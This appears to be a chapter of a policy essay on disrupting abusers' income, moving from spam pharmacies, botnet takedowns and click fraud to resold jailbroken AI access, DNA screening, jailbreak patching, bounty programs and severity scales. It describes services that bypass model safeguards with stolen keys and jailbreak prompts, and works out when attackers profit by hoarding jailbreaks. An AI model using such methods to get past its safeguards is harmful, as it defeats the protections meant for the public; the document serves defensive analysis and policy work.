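Companies whose products spammers counterfeited soon tried something similar. A software maker would buy a counterfeit of its own product from a spam-advertised shop and report the shop to the card network. The network found the bank that had taken the payment and threatened to fine it unless it acted. In June 2011 Visa also classed online pharmacies as high-risk merchants and adopted a more aggressive schedule of fines.

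McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the effect by trying to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programs and 15 software programs over two years. Of these orders, 429 succeeded. They also obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. The table shows what happened the next time they bought from a program that had stopped using an account.

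| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Most programs that received complaints therefore moved to another bank, but moving was expensive. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, and a merchant they expel is likely to lose that money. A program that took in $2 million a month, with 10% held for six months, could lose $1.2 million, while the test purchase that started the process cost a few tens of dollars.

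Sellers of pirated software suffered most. After a complaint, purchases stopped succeeding for 6 of 16 software accounts, compared with 4 of 32 pharmacy accounts. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of one manufacturer, which had pursued every software program and each new account it opened, so even banks that liked risky business had no reason to take such a client. A member of a Russian-speaking forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software, and reported a week later that all the programs had closed. Pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and the drug companies' complaints covered fewer of them.

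The evidence isn't perfect. A Latvian bank that several programs selling software used collapsed for unrelated reasons in the same month as the manufacturer's campaign. A program that refused the researchers' orders may also have still been selling to everyone else.

#### How the sellers fought back

If a seller could recognize test buyers and refuse their orders, nobody could connect the shop to its bank. Fourteen pharmacy programs telephoned customers before accepting an order. Others required a scan of a driving licence, a credit card or a prescription, or refused cards from particular issuers. These filters also produced false positives, turning away real customers. After one program began asking new customers for photo identification, one of its spammers complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Some programs served only existing customers, although repeat orders made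 up just 30% of sales at one group of pharmacies.

Two programs selling software kept their banks by removing the complaining manufacturer's products, since only the owner of a brand could complain about it. Several pharmacies switched from Viagra to its generic equivalent for the same reason, though they risked losing customers who didn't recognize the name. Many also lied about what they sold. In 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one, such as groceries or cosmetics. One program selling software took payments through a car rental agency in Spain. Banks closed such accounts as soon as they found out, whoever reported them, so these arrangements broke down more easily.

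A few software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, reportedly without success. People shopping for cheap software have little reason to learn a new way to pay.

### Why shutting down a server company helped for only four months

Defenders tried shutting down attackers' servers before anyone tried going through the banks. McColo, a Californian hosting company, housed the servers that controlled six major botnets. On 11 November 2008, after an investigation by The Washington Post, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off.

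Google's *2008* (2009) put the immediate fall in spam at 70%, and Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, put it at about 60%. When McColo came back online for a few hours through another carrier, its botnets started sending again. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that spam had returned to its old volume by the second half of March 2009. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also reported a full recovery, based on a security vendor's data. If the volume climbed back steadily over those four months, the shutdown prevented about six weeks' worth of spam.

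Mail providers did not all benefit equally from the McColo shutdown. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. One of the provider's simple defenses, rejecting messages to addresses that did not exist, had stopped up to 900,000 messages on some days, but stopped only about 50,000 a day after the shutdown. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of what remained. The botnets that disappeared had been sending the spam that was easiest to recognize, so a provider that relied on these simple checks saw less improvement in its customers' inboxes.

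Later shutdowns achieved even less. Spam recovered in less than a month after the hosting company 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Defenders then attacked the botnets directly, but spammers could "buy, rent, or deploy another." Google suspected that spammers had learned from McColo not to depend so heavily on one company. Closing an easily replaced supplier may therefore make the next shutdown less effective.

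### Click fraud, where the defender pays the attacker

An ad network pays publishers itself, so it doesn't have to persuade a bank to act. But it often doesn't know whom it is paying. A publisher can pass advertisements on to smaller publishers, who may pass them on again. Each keeps a share of the money, and no company sees the whole chain of payments.

*Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) traces the money from ZeroAccess, a botnet that controlled an estimated 1.9 million computers in August 2013. One version of its software clicked on advertisements in a hidden browser window. Another waited for the computer's owner to search for something, then sent the owner's next click to an advertiser. This second kind of fraud was extremely hard to detect because the visitors were real people who sometimes bought something.

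On 5 December 2013 Microsoft and Europol took down the servers that directed the clicking. Within hours the botnet's operators sent out new instructions, and some of the fraud resumed. The next day they stopped it themselves, for reasons nobody knows, and left the words "WHITE FLAG" in their software. They started again in March 2014.

The interruption let the researchers see which sellers of clicks depended on ZeroAccess, because those sellers' traffic should have collapsed at the takedown. Honest sellers' traffic can also drop suddenly, for example when an advertiser's budget runs out, so the researchers also checked how many of each seller's clicks came from parts of the internet with infected computers. They identified 54 seller accounts that got most of their clicks from the botnet. From these accounts, they roughly estimated that each day ZeroAccess produced a million false clicks and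 cost advertisers about $100,000. An ad network with such a list can stop paying those accounts without seizing any servers.

#### Paying less for suspicious clicks

Ad networks can also cut a publisher's income without proving fraud. Under a system called smart pricing, the network charges advertisers less for a publisher's clicks if few of that publisher's visitors buy something. Pearce and colleagues give the example of two publishers who each send advertisers 100 real visitors, ten of whom buy. One publisher adds 100 fake clicks, which lowers its sales rate from 10% to 5%, so the network halves the price of its clicks. If the normal price is $1 per click, advertisers pay $100 for the honest publisher's 100 clicks and $100 for the dishonest publisher's 200, so the fake clicks earn nothing.

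Fraudsters responded by faking the sales signals too. *ViceROI* (Dave, Guha and Zhang, 2013) demonstrated this with a nonsensical advertisement that led to a form asking for a "mobile pen number" and an "eyelid email". In 26 days, 734 visitors submitted the form, 422 of them through two publishers that used ZeroAccess. The software waited 60 to 160 seconds, then submitted the form blank. The paper recommended that smart pricing count only real purchases, because those would cost the fraudster money.

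The ViceROI detection method looks at how much each publisher earns and ignores how the clicks are made. A fraudster has to pay for a botnet and risks prosecution, so the fraud makes sense only if it pays better than honest publishing. ViceROI adds up what a publisher earned from each user and compares the spread of these amounts, on a logarithmic scale, with the average for publishers the ad network trusts. It flags the publisher if the two differ by more than a set amount.

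ViceROI caught 23.6% of the click fraud in three weeks of data from a large ad network, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. When Dave and colleagues ranked it against the network's nearly 100 existing filters on both accuracy and quantity, only one filter did better, and that one targeted a specific attack. ViceROI caught at least six kinds of fraud without any adjustment.

A fraudster can escape ViceROI by earning no more from each user than an honest publisher would. Suppose that limit is five cents, and hijacking a computer costs 18 cents, a typical price in 2011. A fraudster with one publisher account then loses 13 cents on each computer. With four accounts, the fraudster can earn 20 cents from the same computer, because ViceROI checks each publisher separately. The defense therefore works better if publisher accounts are expensive to open.

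#### Paying later, and checking who gets paid

Ad networks also pay in arrears, which gives them time to discover fraud. Google's AdSense program usually pays for a month's clicks about three weeks after the month ends, so a publisher waits three to seven weeks to be paid for a click. If Google discovers the fraud in that time, it can withhold the payment, and the fraudster earns nothing from running the botnet. Honest publishers lose only the use of their money for a few weeks.

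Some fraudsters impersonate well-known publishers. They offer advertisers space on CNN's website, for example, and then show the advertisement on a worthless site or nowhere at all. Digiday's *Study* reported an estimate that this cost large publishers $3.5 million a day. In May 2017 the industry body IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt, a text file that a publisher puts on its website to list the companies allowed to sell its space and their account numbers. An advertiser can look up CNN's file and refuse to buy from any account that isn't in it.

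Adoption rose sharply when Google announced that several of its advertising products would check the lists. The share of publishers with a list reached 44% between mid-September and the end of October, according to Digiday's *‘It can be good to have a big stick’*. Bashir, Arshad and colleagues found in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* that by April 2019, 62% of popular websites that auctioned their advertising space had a list. Buyers mostly respected the lists, although some major exchanges still bought from unlisted sellers. Bashir and colleagues could not measure how much fraud the lists had prevented. The lists do not stop a fraudster who sends bots to their own site if it has a valid list.

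The largest cases have ended in arrests. *Industry collaboration leads to takedown of the “3ve” ad fraud operation* (Bjorke, 2018) describes how Google and the security company White Ops identified the 3ve operation in 2017 and referred it to law enforcement. 3ve had infected more than 1.7 million computers and collected $29 million for fake advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Google, White Ops Uncover Massive Digital Ad-Fraud Scheme*. That is about $17 per computer. The authorities seized 23 domains and obtained warrants for 89 servers, and within 18 hours the traffic had almost disappeared, SecurityWeek reported. Prosecutors charged eight men over 3ve and an earlier operation called Methbot. When AdExchanger's *Why the DOJ finally cracked down on ad fraud* appeared, three were awaiting extradition and five were still at large. An American court later sentenced the head of Methbot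 to ten years in prison. Imprisonment prevents a botnet operator from renting new servers after a shutdown, but by then the ad industry had paid out the $29 million.

### How card thieves get their cash

A thief with a stolen card number can order almost anything online but can't easily withdraw cash, because cash machines require a PIN. Many thieves therefore buy goods and resell them.

*Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015) studied criminal services that help card thieves get goods abroad to be sold. Merchants are suspicious of orders shipped abroad, so the thief sends an item such as a laptop to someone in the cardholder's own country. That person has answered an advertisement for work at home and usually believes the job is genuine. They repackage the laptop and post it abroad, where the thief's partners sell it. The service takes up to half of the value and typically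 drops the worker after about a month, just before the first wages are due. The researchers estimated that such schemes brought in $1.8 billion a year from about 1.6 million cards.

Suppose a thief pays $20 for a card number, one order in four gets past the merchant's checks, and each successful order is for a $1,000 laptop. After the service takes half, the thief receives an average of $125 per card number, for a profit of $105. If merchants and delivery companies learn to recognize the workers' addresses and stop three-quarters of the parcels, the profit falls to about $11. They have a good chance of doing so, because one address receives expensive goods in many different cardholders' names. But the service can recruit another worker more easily than a pharmacy could find another bank, and thieves can avoid parcels by buying gift cards and reselling them at a discount.

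When scam victims send the money themselves, the thing to block is the account that receives it. Britain's refund rule already puts pressure on the banks that hold those accounts.

### Resold access to jailbroken models

Reselling access to AI models is the business most like the spam pharmacies. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of resellers it calls Storm-2139 (unrelated to the Storm botnet). It accused them of using API keys stolen from customers to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud service, and of selling that access along with software that bypassed the safeguards. Some buyers used this access to make sexual images of celebrities.

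A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 the company named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said that members of the group had begun to blame each other, and that some had written to its lawyers accusing others. A website is about as easy to replace as McColo's servers were. Naming people probably does more, because a reseller can change a web address more easily than an identity.

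Stolen keys are still plentiful. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2024 that a thief could run up a bill of more than $46,000 a day on a victim's account, and later found resellers charging about $30 for a month's access. In January 2026 another security company, Pillar Security, reported about 35,000 attacks in 40 days on decoy AI servers it had set up, and linked them to a marketplace that resold access. The proxy networks that opened thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts also resell access.

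*Malla* (Lin et al., 2024) examined 212 malicious AI services. Some used models with no safeguards, and others passed customers' requests to a commercial model with a jailbreak attached. The study recovered 182 jailbreak prompts and found only eight models behind the services. One service, WormGPT, took in more than $28,000 in two months.

The 212 services rely on eight models, a concentration similar to that of the spammers' banks. A developer of one of those models can act without asking anyone else. It can buy a month's access to a reseller's service for $30, send the service a harmless but unmistakable sentence, and search its own records for that sentence to find the account or stolen key behind the service. It can then close the account or warn the customer whose key was stolen, and repeat the test the following week. This is cheaper than the test purchases of pills, and it doesn't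 require reading honest customers' conversations.

Resellers could screen their buyers as the pharmacies did, and would lose customers in the same way. But they have two advantages the pharmacies lacked. Their customers are often used to paying in cryptocurrency, so there may be no bank to complain to. Resellers can also switch to an open-weight model if hosted models become too unreliable, while the pharmacies had no substitute for Visa. Customers would then get a weaker product, which matters more or less depending on the capability gain.

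The way resellers charge also affects how much a closure hurts them. In November 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks found a service called WormGPT 4 on sale for $50 a month or $220 for permanent access. A seller who collects $220 in advance keeps the money when the service stops working, so the buyer bears most of the loss. Repeated closures could still reduce sales by making buyers unwilling to pay in advance.

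### Jailbreaks for crimes that end in a payment

Most fraudsters who jailbreak a model want to take other people's money, and they have to collect it in much the same way as other fraudsters. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to trick people out of their savings still needs an account to receive the money. A bank that freezes the account stops the theft, even if the bank doesn't know about the jailbreak or the attacker used an open-weight model.

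An AI developer usually can't see the payments a fraudster receives, but it may find account numbers or cryptocurrency addresses in the fraudster's requests. Passing these to banks and exchanges, which can't see the requests, could do more good than banning the fraudster.

Cryptocurrency makes it harder to cut off an attacker's income, because no bank can reverse a payment. It failed to replace conventional payments for software pirates because their customers could shop elsewhere, but a company will learn to use it to recover files that a criminal has locked. Victims can still refuse to pay. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware groups on victims' behalf, reported that 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, down from 85% at the start of 2019. The ransomware crew in the earlier example earned $350,000 from each ransom and spent $1,000 on each attempt. It would break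 even by getting into one company in about 300 if 85% of victims paid, but would need to get into one in 80 if only 23% did.

Better backups probably explain some of the change, since a company that can restore its files has less need to pay for them. Backups don't help if the criminal threatens to publish the data instead. Still, cutting the crew's income by almost three-quarters does far more than a developer could by adding $50 to the cost of using a model.

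### When the answer itself is the goal

Spies and terrorists don't need to sell what a model gives them. Closing bank accounts may make it harder for them to buy equipment or subscriptions, but it doesn't take away what they wanted from the jailbreak. The nearest substitute for cutting off income is to find a step after the jailbreak that the attacker can't easily do without, and to ask how many suppliers it has and how quickly an attacker can replace one. Levchenko and colleagues asked the same questions about spam.

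#### Buying DNA

To make some biological weapons, an attacker would have to obtain DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Few people can make long pieces of DNA themselves, so this screening looks like a chokepoint. It applies regardless of which AI model the attacker used, if any.

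But the screening is uneven. When researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, 36 shipped them. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed in *Science* that AI-designed variants of toxic proteins could get past the screening software. The updated software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

At a catch rate of 97%, which would be good for a card issuer, an attacker who could place 23 orders would have about an even chance of getting at least one through if the orders were independent. But a suspicious order comes with a name, a payment and a delivery address, so an attacker may not get a second try if the company reports it. Developers seldom learn that much about an attacker from a blocked prompt.

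The weak point is DNA companies that don't screen orders. The card networks could fine or expel any bank that ignored them, but no single organisation can do that to every DNA company in the world. A 2024 US policy required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 required the policy to be revised. Machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory could also become a way around screening, unless their manufacturers build in the same checks. Closing most of a pharmacy's accounts was enough to ruin its business, but an attacker who wants a biological weapon may need only one order from one supplier.

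Many attacks, such as the teenager's knife attack in Pirkkala, have no such step. Homemade explosives fall in between, because their ingredients have ordinary uses and thousands of shops sell them. European law requires sellers to report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals within 24 hours, but the rule relies on a shopkeeper noticing something odd.

#### Patching software

A hacker, whether a spy or a thief, needs a flaw in the target's software. Repairing the flaw stops everyone who depended on it, including people who found it with a model that has no safeguards. But an attacker who loses one flaw can often find another, much as a spammer can replace a domain name more easily than a bank.

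Repairs also take time to reach the computers that need them. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that attackers took an average of 63 days to start exploiting newly disclosed flaws in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that companies had fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it covered in firewalls and other devices that connect them to the internet, and took a median of 32 days to do it. The five-day and 32-day figures cover different sets of flaws, but together they suggest that a typical target is exposed for several weeks after attackers are ready.

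A jailbroken model may help an attacker turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours, while the same model, used legitimately, can help a defender write and test patches faster. Giving trusted organisations early access to the strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, lets them fix some flaws before attackers can exploit them. Early access helps less at a hospital or small company that takes a month to install a patch.

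## Fixing and sharing jailbreaks before they can be reused

A developer can usually fix a hosted model faster than a hospital can patch its computers, because every user gets the fix at once. The jailbreak then stops working, so a faster fix leaves the attacker fewer uses over which to spread the cost of finding the jailbreak.

The fraudster in the earlier examples spent $2,000 finding a jailbreak and then made $1 per use after costs. At 100 uses a day, they break even after 20 days. A repair after ten days leaves them $1,000 short, and a repair after 30 days leaves them $1,000 ahead. But if software lets them use the jailbreak 10,000 times a day, they break even in under five hours, and a developer that needs a day to respond is too late to stop them from profiting. A repair therefore does more good if the developer also limits how much each account can do.

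### What slow takedowns cost banks

Banks hire specialist takedown companies to get hosting companies to remove phishing sites, which imitate a bank's website to collect customers' passwords. The takedown companies estimated that removal took a few hours, but the researchers Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton found that sites lasted a few days on average. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* (2008), a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, gives the researchers' explanation for the difference.

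Each takedown company kept its own list of phishing sites and did not share it with competitors. If one company found a site imitating a bank that had hired another, the bank's company often never heard about it. Moore and Clayton received lists from both, so they could see what each had missed. Sites stayed up about five days longer if the responsible company never learned of them, and an average of two days longer if it learned late. Moore said in Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* that the company with the contract was unaware of more than a third of the pages imitating banks.

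Moore and Clayton estimated that these delays put an extra $326 million a year at risk, a rough figure that covers only two of several takedown companies. Old sites could still do harm because spammers were sending fresh emails for 75% of the sites that had survived a week and around 60% of those that had survived a month, according to Light Blue Touchpaper (2009). The takedown companies were still refusing to share.

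Antivirus companies also compete, yet they have shared samples of malicious software since the early 1990s. Moore and Clayton thought the banks could force takedown companies to do the same, since the banks paid them and had the most to gain.

Later phishing campaigns left even less time. *Sunrise to Sunset*, which recorded 4.8 million victims visiting phishing pages over a year, found that the average campaign took 21 hours from its start to its last victim. Companies that exchanged lists once a day would learn about many sites only after most of their victims had visited.

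### Blocking a family of jailbreaks from a few examples

A jailbreak is harder to remove than a web page because an attacker can reword it. In "Rapid Response" (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed that when a developer sees a few examples of a new jailbreak, it should have a language model write many variations on them, then train an input classifier on the variations. The classifier learns to recognize the whole family of related jailbreaks instead of one text.

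In their tests, the best method needed only one example of each type of jailbreak. It cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for jailbreaks of the same types, and by a factor of more than 15 for less similar ones. A jailbreak that had worked on 60% of requests would then work on at most 0.25% in the first case and 4% in the second. In either case the fraudster would lose money, because average earnings per use would fall from $2 to 13 cents or less while each use still cost $1. The tests covered only a handful of known types, though, so they don't show how long an attacker would need to find a new one.

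Anthropic's fix for Fable 5 also targeted a single reported technique, and it blocked harmless requests more often. A developer that needs to release a fix quickly may therefore have to accept more false positives and reduce them later.

Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. However, Anthropic acknowledges that a jailbreak may exploit a fundamental capability of the model and take a long time to patch.

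No method helps if the developer ignores the first example. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that a model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply.

Developers also have to carry each fix over to their next model. New models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks, so an attacker who kept an old jailbreak may be able to use it again.

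### When it pays to save a jailbreak

An attacker who finds a jailbreak can save it for later. It could be worth more in a few months if a more capable model comes out, but by then the developer may have fixed it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, works out how long an attacker should wait.

Suppose half of all jailbreaks stop working within *h* months, the jailbreak half-life. The chance that one still works after a delay of *d* months is 0.5^(*d*/*h*). Suppose also that models double in capability every *t* months, and that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. A job that would earn $100 now would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Measured in jobs at today's value, the expected return from waiting is

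*U* = (1 + *d*/*t*) × 0.5^(*d*/*h*)

Waiting a little longer adds value at a rate of 1/*t* per month, but the chance of survival shrinks at a rate of (ln 2)/*h* per month, where ln 2 is about 0.693. The attacker should stop waiting when the gain equals the expected loss:

1/*t* = (1 + *d*/*t*) × (ln 2)/*h*

which rearranges to

*d* = *h*/(ln 2) − *t*

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak now. The essay takes *t* from the research organization METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete and finds that the length doubles roughly every 4.3 months. That gives:

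| Half-life | Best delay | Chance the jailbreak still works | Expected return, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

Waiting stops making sense for attackers when the half-life is below about three months. If they do wait, the attacks developers see today could make their safeguards look stronger than they are, because attackers would be saving their best jailbreaks for better models.

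#### How far to trust the model

The value of a jailbreak may not grow in a straight line. If it doubled every 4.3 months, an attacker whose jailbreak had a longer half-life than that should wait indefinitely. If it could never exceed twice today's value, no attacker should wait more than 4.3 months. METR's measure also tracks what models can do rather than what criminals can earn from them. A fraudster whose chatbot already writes convincing messages may gain little from a model that can work unsupervised for a day.

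A jailbreak's value depends on its capability gain over the attacker's other tools, which also improve. If open-weight models improve as fast as hosted ones, the gap between them may stay the same, and the attacker would then gain nothing by waiting.

The formula also assumes that the attacker can use the jailbreak only once. In practice, an attacker can do a job today and keep the jailbreak for later, at the risk that today's job exposes it. With a half-life of 12 months, the later job is worth 1.9 times as much as today's, so doing both is worthwhile if the chance that today's job leads to a repair is below 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 53%. For an attacker who plans ten later jobs and expects the jailbreak to last through all of them, the threshold falls to about 5%.

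Detecting jailbreaks faster when someone uses them therefore gives attackers with big plans more reason to save theirs for later. But if developers or outside researchers find jailbreaks that nobody has used yet, *h* falls and saving them becomes less attractive. Attackers would then use more of their jailbreaks early, on weaker models, and so reveal them.

Most attackers in the Cisco Talos logs wanted money soon, so few seemed likely to save a jailbreak for a year. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as others stockpile software flaws, but presents this as a judgment, not a finding. A spy agency could wait because it has less need of income.

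Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether a jailbreak's half-life is two months or 24, and the advice depends heavily on which it is. The essay cites an estimate that half of unknown flaws in ordinary software survive for about five years. By the formula, a jailbreak with that half-life would be worth saving for nearly seven years, and nobody can predict what AI models will be like anywhere near that far ahead.

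### The market for jailbreaks

Developers can shorten the half-life by paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, but the bounty has to compete with what the finder could get elsewhere. Suppose a reseller has 200 customers who each pay $30 a month for access to a jailbroken model. A jailbreak that lasts six months brings in $36,000 before other costs, so the reseller might outbid a developer that offers $15,000. If the developer usually fixes jailbreaks within a month, the same jailbreak brings in only $6,000, so the developer could outbid the reseller with less than $15,000.

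A finder who sells a jailbreak to criminals also risks prosecution, and a buyer who sees it demonstrated may copy it without paying. But an unscrupulous finder could sell a jailbreak first and then claim the bounty. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak if they lack a legitimate, well-paid way to report it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers have to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept the company's grading without seeing the criteria. Anthropic also opened an unpaid program for cyberattack jailbreaks on Fable 5 after the model's suspension. Anyone can join without signing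 a confidentiality agreement. Participants can tell other developers whose models are affected, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws.

#### Why companies want confidentiality

Publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed saves every attacker the work of finding it, so companies have good reason to ask for silence until then. Their confidentiality agreements go further. Anthropic's program for reporting weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. It is also unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn another whose model has the same weakness.

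Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect less honorable motives. A company that advertises how well its model resists attacks has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Legal scholars have also warned that written records of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence, which would give a company a reason not to acknowledge a report. Both critics work with people who find jailbreaks, and they have not shown that any company ignored a report for fear of being sued.

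Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead of a jailbreak program because it thinks fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that users could complain about a particular answer but had no way to describe the method that produced it. A developer needs to know the method to block a family of jailbreaks.

#### A proposed clearinghouse

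Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse handle reports for the whole industry:

- It would accept reports all year from users and researchers whose identity it had checked.
- It would grade them by a published standard, with help from outside experts.
- It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and keep the jailbreak confidential for a limited period while they fixed it.
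- It would then help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release statistics on how severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

The statistics would make it possible to estimate *h*. The proposal is modeled on CERT/CC, a center at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated the repair of software flaws between companies since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, though it depends on developers choosing to respond.

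A clearinghouse would be a target for spies and criminals, because it would hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models. It would also have to set a single deadline for developers that work at very different speeds. A short deadline could let the details become public while a slow company's model was still vulnerable, but a long one would leave users of the fast companies' models uninformed for no benefit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would partly avoid this by having researchers describe their work only at a high level and keep the full prompts confidential.

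### Deciding which jailbreaks to fix first

A company that invites reports may get more than it can handle. 0DIN, which runs a bounty program for flaws in AI models, receives hundreds of submissions a month and uses a severity score to sort them.

Anthropic published a draft scale for cyberattack jailbreaks in early July 2026, after Fable 5's suspension had shown that companies and officials had no agreed way to describe how bad one was. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It scores a jailbreak on four axes, each of which roughly matches a term in the profit formula:

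| Axis | What raises the score | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have | Value of a success, *v* |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of target and task | Number of uses, *n* |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less skill and effort | Marginal cost, *c* |
| Discoverability | The technique is easier to find, or already public | Fixed cost, *F* |

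If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores. Otherwise the scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were five, one critical jailbreak would be as serious as 125 low ones.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

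The Amazon researchers' jailbreak would probably get a 0 as well, if Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic therefore had an interest in a scale that puts capability gain first, though that doesn't make it the wrong choice. The discoverability score is more questionable, because the developer can't know whether a spy agency has already found a technique and is saving it. A technique still gets the lowest score if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter has kept it secret.

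#### What a score leaves out

A team should start with whichever repair prevents the most daily harm per day of work, which may not be the one for the most severe jailbreak. Suppose one jailbreak causes $5,000 of harm a day and takes five days to fix, while another causes $2,000 a day and takes one day. If the team fixes the more harmful one first, the two jailbreaks cause $25,000 and $12,000 of harm before they are fixed, or $37,000 in total. If it fixes the other one first, the jailbreaks cause $30,000 and $2,000, or $32,000 in total.

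Software companies have used a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for nearly two decades to rate flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The score measures how bad a flaw could be, not whether anyone is exploiting it. A newer system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Companies that use it can reduce risk by the same amount with about an eighth of the repair work.

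Jailbreaks have no public equivalent of EPSS. A developer could build a private one by searching its stored conversations for each reported technique, then fix the ones that attackers already use. That would help against the common criminals in the Cisco Talos logs, but it would miss a jailbreak that someone was saving for later, because the stored conversations would contain no trace of it.

A jailbreak's severity also depends on what the model can access. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that can change a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot, and only the company using the model knows which it has. Resilient Cyber doubts that most companies will adjust severity ratings to account for this, since most never did with CVSS.

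Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three of Anthropic's axes. A common scale would let companies tell each other how urgent a jailbreak is without arguing over definitions. But the companies whose models are graded would still write the grading rules, and Resilient Cyber had argued in the summer that a body outside the industry's control would be more credible.

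### Sharing between companies

Companies that share the jailbreaks they find can shorten a jailbreak's life more than any one company could alone. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models, and each company would discover it independently with a half-life of 12 months. On average, the first company finds it after about four months and the last after about three years. If the first company tells the others, all four can start their repairs after four months. The half-life until that first discovery is three months, which is about where saving a jailbreak stops being worthwhile in the hoarding model. The benefit of sharing is smaller if all four companies tend to miss the same jailbreaks.

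The Frontier Model Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as people trying to gain unauthorized access to models, and dangerous capabilities. Companies may use what they receive only to improve safety and security. The Forum also had to design the exchange to comply with competition law and protect trade secrets.

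Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements, but doesn't give figures for how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them, or how many they fixed as a result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) said the details of how the agreement was used were unclear, and in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for public information on it.

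Email providers and banks share some information much faster. A mail server can look up a sender on a shared blocklist while the message is arriving, so once one organization identifies a spam source, thousands of others can block it within minutes. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants whose accounts banks have closed for reasons such as fraud, and banks have to check it before they accept a new merchant.

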